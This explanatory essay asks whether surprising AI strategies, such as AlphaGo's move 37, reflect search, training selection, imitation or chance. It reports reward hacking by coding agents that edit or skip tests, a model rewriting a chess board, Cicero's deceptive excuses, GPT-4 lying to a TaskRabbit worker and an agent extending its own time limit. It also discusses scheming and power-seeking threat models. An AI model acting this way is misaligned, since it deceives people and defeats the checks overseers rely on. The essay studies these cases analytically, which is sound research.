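# Unusual but effective strategies as evidence of consequence-driven search

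## The question and the possible explanations

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes win a game or earn a high score with a strategy that no observer expected. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board as move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea is now part of how people play Go, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes.

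A coding agent is a program that writes and runs software to carry out a person's request. When its work fails a test, the agent sometimes changes the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists altering tests, skipping tests and rewriting expected outputs among the ways such agents get a passing grade.

People tend to reason about both cases in the same way. The strategy is strange, so ordinary habit does not explain it. Most strange strategies fail but this one works, so something must have picked it because it works. The obvious candidate is the system itself, which must have compared its options and taken the best. This process is called consequence-driven search here, and it means choosing an action by generating options, predicting or trying their results, and keeping the one whose results score best.

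An unusual but effective strategy is only partial evidence that the system found it by searching over consequences. Even if something selected the strategy for its results, that may have happened months earlier, in training, or years earlier, among people whose behaviour the system reproduces. Sometimes nothing selected the strategy for its results.

### Policies, rewards and graders

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Go, an action is a move; for a language model, it is the next piece of text. Engineers produce policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number (the reward) that reflects how things turned out, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. In imitation learning, training adjusts the policy to reproduce examples of what people did, without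 scoring the outcomes.

Current language models first learn to continue a vast body of human text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as mathematics and coding. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. Some of its output consists of commands, and it receives the results as more text.

Reward comes from a grader, which is the program, model or person that scores a system's output. Sometimes the system can read and change parts of its own grader. In the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), the agent works on each problem in a directory of four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a set of test cases and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can view, edit and run all four. It can write a program that solves the problem, write one that looks up the expected answers in the test file, or rewrite the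 script so that everything passes. The last two are reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the intended task. To catch programs that look up the answers, *EvilGenie* holds back 30 per cent of the test cases, up to a maximum of ten, and the agent is not told that they exist.

Dharna and colleagues discuss brilliant strategies such as Move 37 alongside cheats such as editing a test, on the ground that both come from the same optimisation process, which rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person has done it before or would approve of it. That seems right as an account of reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't establish where any particular strategy came from.

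### Four explanations

The system may have searched while choosing its action, which is called decision-time search. This search can happen outside the neural network. For example, a coding agent searches by trial and error when it runs the tests, finds that they fail, changes the test file and reruns the tests successfully. A Go program cannot take back its moves, so it has to search through predicted positions.

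Writers disagree about how much this explanation requires. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By that definition, behaviour alone cannot make a system an optimizer. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets a looser standard for what it calls "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A system qualifies if what it does is close enough to this to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner but leaves open the case of AlphaStar, a program that carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft. He adds that the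 outputs of a language model like GPT-3 may not directly show whether the model is planning. Even by his standard, then, a single impressive performance does little to establish whether a system plans.

Training may instead have selected the strategy. For example, an agent might edit a test more or less by accident during reinforcement learning and receive full marks, which makes the training procedure slightly increase the probability of that edit. After enough repetitions, the agent edits tests whenever it meets a failing one, without ever having predicted what an edit would achieve. This is selection in training, the process by which actions that earned reward in training become more likely later, whether or not the system looks ahead. Silver similarly describes AlphaGo's practice against itself as a process that keeps trying variations, adopts what works and accumulates millions of "micro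 discoveries". A strategy that seems to have appeared suddenly may therefore have developed through steps too small for anyone to notice.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference between these two explanations with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a person searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. In their terms, it *has been optimized* to hold water but does not *optimize for* holding water. A trained network could be like the cap, or it could run a search of its own, and its good results are compatible with either.

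The third possible explanation is imitation: the system produces the strategy because people or other systems produced or described it, in the training data or in the text the model was given. Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, often went silent when it was about to disappoint an ally, then apologised in the next round for not having seen the ally's message in time. The excuse often worked, and it looks like calculated deceit. But Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that human players presumably write such things after a silence, and that Cicero had learned from their messages. Imitation therefore probably explains the apology. The silence, however, came from a check on likely consequences. Cicero generated several honest messages about its plans, and a filter that checked whether sending each one would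 be strategically advantageous rejected them all.

Finally, the strategy may be an accident or a mistake. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, so it occasionally takes unlikely ones, and some of them turn out well. Go players first thought move 37 was an error by the person placing AlphaGo's stones. With language models, the more common worry is that the model misunderstood its instructions. In one log that *The Verification Horizon* classes as tampering, an agent added a new file to a project's tests while acknowledging an instruction about leaving the tests alone. The agent repeated the instruction as "DON'T have to modify", which in ordinary English means that changes aren't required, not that they are forbidden. Programmers who fix a bug also often add a test for it. The agent may have been cheating, but on this evidence it may equally have taken the instruction literally.

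Some of the quantitative evidence is open to a similar doubt. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between scores on visible tests, which try each feature of a program separately, and hidden tests, which use the features in combination. Every leading agent scores near the maximum on the visible tests. The gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code, and it is larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* interprets the gap as evidence that agents work to the tests and neglect what the user wanted, which is plausible. But a weak programmer acting in good faith also produces large programs whose parts work separately and fail together, and the larger gap for smaller models fits that explanation at least as well.

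Misunderstanding can also make a system look better than it is. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid puzzles into text and gave them to language models. Each puzzle has a reward that the model can observe and a safety objective that it cannot. Without any training on the puzzles, the models earned high observed reward and did badly on the hidden objective, and some of the behaviour that looked safe came from failing to understand the puzzle. Reinforcement learning on this task therefore cannot have produced the gap between the two scores. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained a model on the observed reward, the existing gap widened, because the model settled early on strategies that already earned reward and never reached the safer ones.

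### Where the selecting was done

Decision-time search, selection in training and imitation have more in common than the usual argument over "real planning" suggests, because in all three, consequences usually determined which strategy survived. They differ in whose consequences these were and when they occurred.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner worked out the general idea for living things in *Selection by Consequences* (1981), which groups three processes: natural selection; operant conditioning, in which behaviour that brings a reward becomes more frequent; and the evolution of cultures, in which groups with useful practices last longer. In all three, variations arise and their results determine which ones persist. None requires foresight. "Only past consequences figure in selection," Skinner wrote. A species has eyes because ancestors who saw a little better left more offspring, not in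 order that its members may see better. He said the same of learned behaviour, since earlier results shaped it and its present results merely resemble them. If an agent's habit of editing tests came from training, similar high scores in the past caused it, not the high score it gets today.

Skinner also saw that the form of a behaviour does not reveal which process produced it. An animal may defend a territory because defenders in its ancestry survived, because defending has been rewarded in its own life, or because its group maintains the practice. Two processes can also contribute to the same behaviour. A duckling follows its mother partly through inheritance and partly because being near her is rewarding. Skinner treated imitation as a way of benefiting from selection that took place in someone else's life, just as people who take advice or follow instructions benefit from what others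 have already learned.

His scheme leaves out creatures that test an option without performing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett included them in a ranking of imagined creatures, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) summarises in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Darwinian creatures adapt only through genetic mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error within their lifetimes. Popperian creatures test options internally and try only the better ones in the world, and Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to adopt what others have discovered. Among machines, selection in training makes a system Skinnerian, decision-time search makes it Popperian (though a coding agent that runs real tests is still trying its options in the world), and imitation makes it Gregorian. Godfrey-Smith prefers to let the categories overlap, so that a Skinnerian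 creature can also be Darwinian. They should overlap for machines too, because a language model can copy a trick from human text, have reward strengthen it, and then weigh it against alternatives when deciding what to do.

Dennett holds that every adaptive improvement must depend on some process of generating and testing. Godfrey-Smith is less sure, and he adds to Dennett's account creatures that learn only which events go together, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell precedes food. Learning to predict text looks more like this than like trial and error. The model learns what people tend to write next, whether or not they had good reasons for writing it. Often they did, and in those cases the selection took place among people. But people also pass on practices that never helped anyone, and a model can copy those just as easily. If one of these practices happens to succeed in a new setting,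 it was not selected for that success.

When a system uses a strange but effective strategy, it is therefore useful to ask where that strategy was selected, if it was selected at all. We have to ask this about each behaviour separately. In *context dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue about how far learned habits differ from planning, Gillen and mattmacdermott consider a system that chooses its chess moves by looking ahead but chooses its jokes by repeating ones it has met, regardless of their effect. Gillen also points out that an observer who sees an agent get around an obstacle must know a lot about the agent's history to be sure that it is not repeating something it did before.

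The answer matters most for judging what a system might do next. Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity applies only to systems that have advanced capabilities, plan as agents, and understand what they would gain from power over people. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go. Planning is a condition because a system that searches can find a harmful strategy that nobody demonstrated and training never rewarded, whereas an imitator is more limited to what it was shown. mattmacdermott imagines an AI researcher, trained on human examples, that could hack into a server for more processors but never does, because recombining human research habits does not lead it to do so. Gillen doubts that this limit would hold in a system capable of original research, because the creative parts of such research are further from the training data than stealing processors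 is.

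## How much a rare, successful strategy should count, and what chance can produce

Deciding between the four explanations means comparing how well each one predicts what the system did. Probability theory has a rule for this. Take two explanations, A and B, and start with the odds between them before the observation. Then multiply by how much more probable the observation is under A than under B:

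odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability of the observation if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) shows why this ratio matters more than improbability. If you met four people, the probability that their birthdays would all fall on 4 October by chance is about 1 in 18 billion. The probability that they would fall on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 25 December, in that order, is the same, yet only the first set is startling. If the rival explanation is a party for people who share a birthday, the first set has a probability of 1 in 365, about 49 million times its probability by chance, and the second has a probability of zero.

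A vague alternative to chance gains less support from the evidence than a specific one. If the alternative is only that the dates follow some pattern, we have to divide its probability among all the patterns that would have qualified, such as the same month, neighbouring days or the same day of different months. "The system searched" is vague in this way, because it predicts a good result but not which strategy will produce it.

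### Rarity and success

"Unusual but effective" combines two measurements, rarity and success. Rarity is how improbable the strategy is under a reference model of ordinary or imitated behaviour. Success is how well its result ranks against those other strategies would have achieved.

Rarity alone is weak evidence, because almost anything is rare if described in enough detail. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. By move 21, 99 per cent of opening sequences had not appeared in any earlier game in the collection.

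Researchers sometimes treat rarity as evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research on AI deception, discusses a study in which language models played chess against the strong program Stockfish. OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74 per cent of its games, which is plainly cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might equally have been playing badly.

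Success alone is not good evidence of search either. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves in the Go data matched the choice of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A network that reproduced professional play perfectly would match KataGo about as often without looking ahead.

A strategy's rarity is evidence against imitation, because a copied strategy should be about as common as it was in the source. Its success is evidence against chance, because most random departures from good play are bad. Neither is evidence against selection in training, which can turn a strategy that nobody uses into a habit.

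Rarity also depends on whose behaviour the reference model describes. The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of 100 or 200. Noam Brown, who led its development, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that strong players had long ignored such bets because weak players make them for no reason. The bets would therefore have been extraordinary under a model of expert poker, but not under a model of everyone who plays.

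The dates of the games used to build the reference model also matter. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to score the quality of each move. Before AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, the move that first made a game unlike any earlier one scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09. A reference model built from games before 2016 would therefore give wrong estimates of how rare and how risky a new move was in 2020.

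An ordinary strategy, by contrast, is hardly any evidence against search. Processes that select for results often find the same strategies people did, because people also kept what worked. David Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences while practising against itself, and only later replaced some of them with its own. As a made-up example, suppose a searching program plays a startling good move on 1 per cent of turns and an imitator does so on 0.01 per cent. One such move multiplies the odds that the program is searching by 100, while a turn without one multiplies them by about 0.99. Even 100 ordinary turns in a row, treated as independent evidence, would only reduce the odds to a little over a third of their starting value.

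### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on success. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the preferences of the supposed optimizer, and find the share that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. Applied to a choice among options, the measure is:

optimization power = −log₂(share of options that do at least as well)

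The result is 2 bits if one option in four does as well, and 10 bits if only one in 1,024 does. Each further bit halves the fraction of options that do as well. Yudkowsky takes the number to measure how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing, and infers that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for an optimizing process.

A reader objected beneath the essay that this resembles a familiar mistake in statistics. The measure gives the probability of doing at least this well without optimization, but the weighing rule uses the probability of the actual outcome under each explanation. If any real optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is right, and it applies to any argument that infers search solely from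 the fact that chance would rarely produce the result.

The measure also needs a list of options. In Go, the options are the legal moves, but a coding task has no natural list. If the list includes every string the agent could type, any program that runs will get an enormous score, and adding more gibberish to the list will raise it further.

Judging how rare a success is also requires a ranking of outcomes. An honest solution and a rewritten test script that passes everything tie for first place in the grader's ranking, but the rewritten script is near the bottom of the user's. An observer who works out the ranking from the behaviour itself can make anything look optimized. Whatever sequence 30 coin tosses produce, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that a supposed preference must save more information in predicting events than it takes to state.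 The coin-toss claim fails this test because stating the exact sequence takes as much information as it saves.

Counting every legal move equally ignores rarity, because a textbook move and a bizarre one get the same number of bits if they are equally good. One remedy is to weight each move by its probability under the reference model. If ordinary players find a move at least as good as the bizarre one 30 per cent of the time, the bizarre move gets −log₂(0.3), or about 1.7 bits, however improbable it was. To score highly, a strategy has to do better than nearly everything that ordinary behaviour produces, which is a more demanding standard than being unusual and happening to work.

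Even a high score does not show when the selection happened. Another comment on the essay points out that the measure does not count trials. A program that compares 1,000 options before moving and a habit that survived 1,000 rounds of training could both score about 10 bits.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the weighing rule to behaviour and has the same limit. In the test, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the "device" explanation, a fixed table determines the next move from the last move and what is directly ahead. Under the "agent" explanation, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by a best route, with occasional errors. The two explanations start with equal probability, so the triangle's path determines the final odds.

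But an "agent" in this sense is anything whose behaviour is better predicted by assuming a goal than by using a table of responses. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, plays well even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would have to list a vast number of weights, whereas "it tries to win at Go" takes a few words. Their method can therefore favour "agent" for a network that does no explicit search when it moves. It distinguishes goal-like behaviour from simple reactions, but doesn't show whether that behaviour comes from search at decision time or selection during training.

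### What chance can produce

Chance is the easiest of the four explanations to quantify, and people regularly underestimate it. As an invented example, suppose each position in a game offers 200 moves that a player hardly ever makes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, roughly the probability AlphaGo gave to a human playing move 37. The probability that the player makes any one of the 200 on a given turn is 200 × 1/10,000, or 2 per cent.

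Most of these moves will be bad. Suppose one in 100 is as good as the best ordinary move. A rare and good move then appears on 0.02 per cent of turns. The chance of at least one in a game of 100 turns is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. Over a five-game match the chance is nearly 10 per cent, and 1,000 games would include about 20 with such a move, even though this player does not look ahead or learn. If one rare move in ten is good instead of one in 100, the chance in a single game rises to 18 per cent.

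The 1 in 10,000 figure is the probability of one move named in advance. Nobody named this move in advance, and observers would have been just as surprised by any of the other good ones, on any turn, so a surprise of this kind was more likely than that. Given enough opportunities, almost any outlandish thing will happen, a principle the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called the law of truly large numbers. CHANCE, a course on probability, uses it to explain why the enormous odds that news reports attach to coincidences are overstated. The best-known illustration is that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

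Language models have far more opportunities than Go players to produce a rare result by chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how risk grows with the scale of use by extrapolating from probabilities measured on a test set, since nobody can check billions of queries before release. A response with a probability of one in a million should appear about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

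Repeated success quickly strengthens the evidence against chance. In the invented game, rare moves made by chance are good 1 per cent of the time, while those of a player selected for results, by whatever process, are good 80 per cent of the time. Each good rare move therefore multiplies the odds against chance by 80, and three out of three multiply them by 512,000.

Bad rare moves count as evidence against selection. A rare move turns out bad with probability 0.99 under chance and 0.2 under selection, so each bad one divides the odds in favour of selection by about five. If the player made five rare moves and only one was good, the combined evidence favours chance by more than seven to one, but an observer who remembers only the good move will conclude that it favours selection.

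The multiplication is also valid only if the successes are separate pieces of evidence. A fixed network that always chooses its most probable move will make the same lucky move every time it meets the same position, so ten repetitions are no more evidence than one. If an agent makes the same edit in 50 different projects, the edit is no accident, but the agent may be repeating a habit from training rather than considering the results each time.

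### A coding agent edits a test

The full calculation compares all four explanations at once. Suppose a coding agent fails a test, changes the expected answer in the test file and gets full marks. For simplicity, this example assumes that exactly one explanation is the main source of the edit, and each starts with a probability of 25 per cent. All the figures are invented.

The next step is to estimate how probable the edit would be under each explanation. Suppose the probability is 0.3 under both decision-time search and selection in training, because either can lead an agent to a successful edit. Suppose it is 0.1 under imitation, since programmers do sometimes change tests, and 0.01 under chance. Multiplying each figure by 0.25 and dividing by the total gives 42 per cent for search, 42 per cent for selection in training, 14 per cent for imitation and 1.4 per cent for chance.

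The edit almost rules out chance, but it doesn't help distinguish search from selection in training. Both explanations gave the edit the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A stranger or more successful edit would help only if it were more probable under one explanation than the other.

A different kind of observation can separate the explanations. Suppose someone tells the agent that any solution with edited tests will score zero, and the agent stops editing. We can set the probability of stopping at 0.9 under search, because an agent that compares results should nearly always stop, and at 0.2 under selection in training, because a trained habit would mostly continue. We can set it at 0.3 under imitation, because people who hear such a warning sometimes change course, and at 0.5 under chance, because that explanation includes misread instructions,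 which a clearer instruction may or may not correct. The probabilities of the explanations then become 74 per cent for search, 16 for selection in training, 8 for imitation and 1.4 for chance.

How much to trust the 74 per cent figure depends on which inputs it is sensitive to. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time, as rounded percentages in the order search / selection in training / imitation / chance.

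| Input changed | After the edit | After the agent also stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 / 42 / 14 / 1 | 74 / 16 / 8 / 1 |
| Edit five times as likely by chance (0.05) | 40 / 40 / 13 / 7 | 70 / 16 / 8 / 6 |
| Edit three times as likely by imitation (0.3) | 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 64 / 14 / 21 / 1 |
| Starting probabilities of 15 / 60 / 15 / 10 | 19 / 75 / 6 / 0 | 50 / 44 / 6 / 1 |
| Trained habit stops more often when warned (0.6) | 42 / 42 / 14 / 1 | 56 / 37 / 6 / 1 |

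The estimate for chance could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the conclusion much, but the starting probabilities matter far more. An investigator who knows that the agent went through long reinforcement learning on tasks with editable tests might well start by treating selection in training as four times as probable as search. The edit doesn't change that ratio, and even after the agent stops, the two explanations are about equally probable.

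The last row matters most, because training can produce the habit "edit the test unless the instructions warn against it" as easily as "edit the test". If such a habit would stop 90 per cent of the time, search and selection in training are tied again at 47 per cent each, and the second observation doesn't help distinguish them. A test that changes what is rewarded is therefore useful only to the extent that there is good reason to think a trained habit would have failed it.

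The edit's overall rarity does not affect the results. Dividing all four of its probabilities by ten, to 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001, leaves every result in the first row unchanged.

### How the case came to light

The calculation assumed that the investigator watched one run and saw an edit. Suppose instead that a colleague looked through 1,000 runs and sent the investigator one because it contained an edit. At a probability of 0.01 per run, chance alone would almost certainly produce at least one such run. The other three explanations would too, so all four likelihoods are close to 1 and the example barely changes the starting probabilities. The number of runs with an edit is informative, because it should be about 300 of the 1,000 under either search or selection in training, 100 under imitation and 10 under chance.

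Most famous cases became public because someone found them surprising and passed them on. For *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues circulated a call for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially where the behaviour might seem unsafe, and approached some researchers who had already told them such stories. They selected 26 accounts, 16 new and 10 from the public record. They left out most staged tests of manipulation or coercion and concentrated on surprises that arose during other research.

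The collection does not estimate rates, and could not, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened. The accounts show that unexpected behaviour occurs in many kinds of system, but they cannot show that it is "commonplace" in modern AI, although the abstract says they do. In the invented game, 2 per cent of games contain a rare and good move by chance, so asking the players of 1,300 games for their best surprises would also produce about 26 stories.

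Some of these stories still contain enough detail on their own to rule out chance. In one, a team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard to maximize its score from a program that rated text for positive sentiment. The model then steered its stories to a wedding party from every prompt the team tried. Chance would not produce such a consistent result, and since the fault appeared under training on that score, selection in training is the obvious explanation.

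Other accounts omit how often the unusual strategy appeared. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, once hit a time limit and edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Its developers say that it did things like this "occasionally" while producing hundreds of papers in a week. Stray edits would be a much more probable explanation if that meant three times than if it meant 300.

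Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which became famous as an invented phrase. Her trainers had noted the most impressive combinations without working out how often sensible ones would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly demanded an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

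Retellings can also leave out the prompting behind a behaviour. GPT-4 famously pretended to be blind to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. A plan that a person supplied is weak evidence of a search by the model, and most versions of the story omit the researcher's role. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

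Collecting more cases helps only in part. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions. That is 0.4 per cent of the transcripts, but it is not the rate at which AI systems misbehave, because the search terms included words related to scheming and people post screenshots that they find striking.

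The trend is more informative than the total number of incidents. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might explain much of the rest. To check this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues would need the number of agent sessions in each month, including those nobody posted about.

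## AlphaGo's move 37, where the search is known

Most strange strategies are hard to explain because nobody outside the system can see how it chose them. AlphaGo is an exception because DeepMind published the program's design, which includes an explicit search, in January 2016, two months before the match against Lee Sedol. We can therefore trace a move that hardly any person would play, from when it first appeared among the program's options to when it was played, and ask which part of the program was responsible.

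### The move

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Players count lines from the nearest edge. Stones on the third line mostly secure territory along the edge, while stones on the fourth line and above mostly build influence towards the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses the opponent towards the edge, so the opponent gains territory there and the player who makes it gains influence.

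A shoulder hit against a stone on the third line gives the opponent only a thin strip of territory. But Lee had just played on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's shoulder hit was on the fifth, and players had long believed that a shoulder hit there gives away too much.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone for move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. According to a contributor to the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, Redmond thought the person entering the moves had made a mistake. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the game to colleagues and suddenly stopped talking. Marc Lanctot, who helped to build AlphaGo, told Dharna and colleagues that the room spent the next hour or two unsure how the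 game would go. These people knew that the program searched, but they couldn't tell whether the search had found a good move or gone wrong.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al.) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee used a similar approach, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.), so the outline below applies to move 37, although some of the numbers may differ.

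A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are far too many sequences of moves to check. AlphaGo needs one estimate of which moves are worth examining and another of who is winning in an unfinished game.

The first estimate comes from a policy network that DeepMind trained to imitate strong players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 of their games on KGS, an online Go server. Training raised the probability the network gave to the move the person had played. On positions kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human move up to 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy on human games, which matched only 24 per cent of moves but chose each one in two microseconds, compared with three milliseconds for the network.

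In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made all the moves it chose in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, which is selection in training in its plainest form. The new network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that runs 100,000 simulations for every move.

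The value network supplies the second estimate, a single number for each position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game. In each game, the human-trained network played both sides up to a random point, the program then made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move.

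During a real game, AlphaGo combines these parts in a tree search. It runs a large number of simulations, each starting from the current board and following one line of moves. At every step within the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(N_total) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move. P is the move's prior probability, which comes from the human-trained policy network. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N_total is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant, set to 5. The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for moves people are likely to play. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the choice gradually comes to depend mostly on Q. An untried move starts with a Q of zero, as if it led to an even game.

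When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, v. The fast policy then plays both sides to the end of the game, which is called a rollout, and the result, z, is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The program mixes the two:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so the two count equally. AlphaGo then includes V in the average for every move on the path to that position. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the best average would be riskier, since an average over a few simulations can be high by luck.

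This is decision-time search by any definition, and it makes AlphaGo play much better. Silver and colleagues rated several versions on a scale where a player with a 230-point lead is expected to win 79 per cent of games. The policy network trained on human games rated 1,517 without search, and the full program on one machine rated 2,890.

AlphaGo played worse when DeepMind used the stronger self-play network to supply the prior probabilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore begins each search from a model of human play, and a move that people avoid starts with a low prior probability.

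### From 1 in 10,000 to the most-visited move

An invented position shows how a move can overcome that disadvantage. Suppose an ordinary move has a prior of 0.5 and an average result of +0.05, which corresponds to a 52.5 per cent chance of winning, and a strange move has a prior of 0.0001. The example leaves out all other moves to keep the arithmetic short, so every simulation goes to the ordinary move until the strange one has the higher score.

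| Simulations so far | Ordinary move (Q + bonus) | Strange move (Q + bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 + 0.248 = 0.298 | 0 + 0.005 = 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
| 18,700 | 0.05 + 0.0183 = 0.0683 | 0 + 0.0684 = 0.0684 |

The search first tries the strange move after about 18,700 simulations, but would have tried it after about 60 if the move's prior had been 0.01.

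Now suppose the strange move really is a little better, with results that average +0.10, a 55 per cent chance of winning. If the early simulations go reasonably well, its score settles near 0.10, the ordinary move's score stays below that, and every new simulation goes to the strange move. The strange move has the most visits once the total passes about 37,400. The ordinary move is simulated again only at about 140,000 simulations, when its bonus has grown enough to close the gap. By then the strange move leads by roughly 121,000 visits to 18,700. Its prior delayed the first trial but has almost no influence on the final choice.

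The early simulations may not go well, however. A rollout ends in a win or a loss, never in +0.10. If the value network gives +0.10 and the first rollout is a win, the move's average is 0.55. If the first rollout is a loss, the average is −0.45, and the search does not return to the move until it has run about four million simulations. At the published speed of about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread, a machine with 40 threads would make the first trial within half a second but might need 100 seconds to make the second. (The real program ran many simulations at once and rescaled the priors before using them, so these figures show only the mechanism.)

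This kind of search also takes longer to try a strange move when the ordinary ones are going well. If the ordinary move already had a 60 per cent chance of winning, the search would first try the strange move after about 170,000 simulations instead of 18,700.

The prior of 0.0001 in the example is the published figure for move 37. After the match, Google published a statement from the DeepMind team that, "based on our data", the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". The statement does not name the model behind the number, but by far the most likely source is the policy network trained on human games, because it was trained to estimate how likely a human was to play each move. Google DeepMind's current web page, *AlphaGo*, shortens the claim to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which could easily be misread as the probability that AlphaGo would play the move. That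 probability was presumably much higher, since AlphaGo's search preferred the move.

If the policy network is the source, the 1-in-10,000 figure describes strong players on an internet server, most of whom were well below Lee's level. The figure may also be imprecise, because the network's 57 per cent accuracy measures how good its first choices are, not whether moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 are played about that often. DeepMind had kept a million positions out of training, each with hundreds of legal moves, which is enough to check such small probabilities as a group.

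### Where the move's value came from

The exploration bonus can lead the search to try a move, but AlphaGo plays the move only if it gets good results. Those results come from only two sources, the rollouts and the value network. The rollout policy had learned from human games, so Kat Bailey (2017) concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the high value of a move that people reject must have come from the value network, and therefore from self-play.

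This is probably right about most of the value, but "must" is too strong. A rollout can score a move that the rollout policy doesn't favour, because the search has already placed the stone when the rollout begins. Human-like play from there can still end in a win more often than usual. The search may also have contributed something of its own. The value network evaluates positions at the edge of the tree, which can be many moves further on. It may have rated the board just after move 37 as nothing special and the positions that followed more highly. In that case, AlphaGo discovered part of the move's merit during the game.

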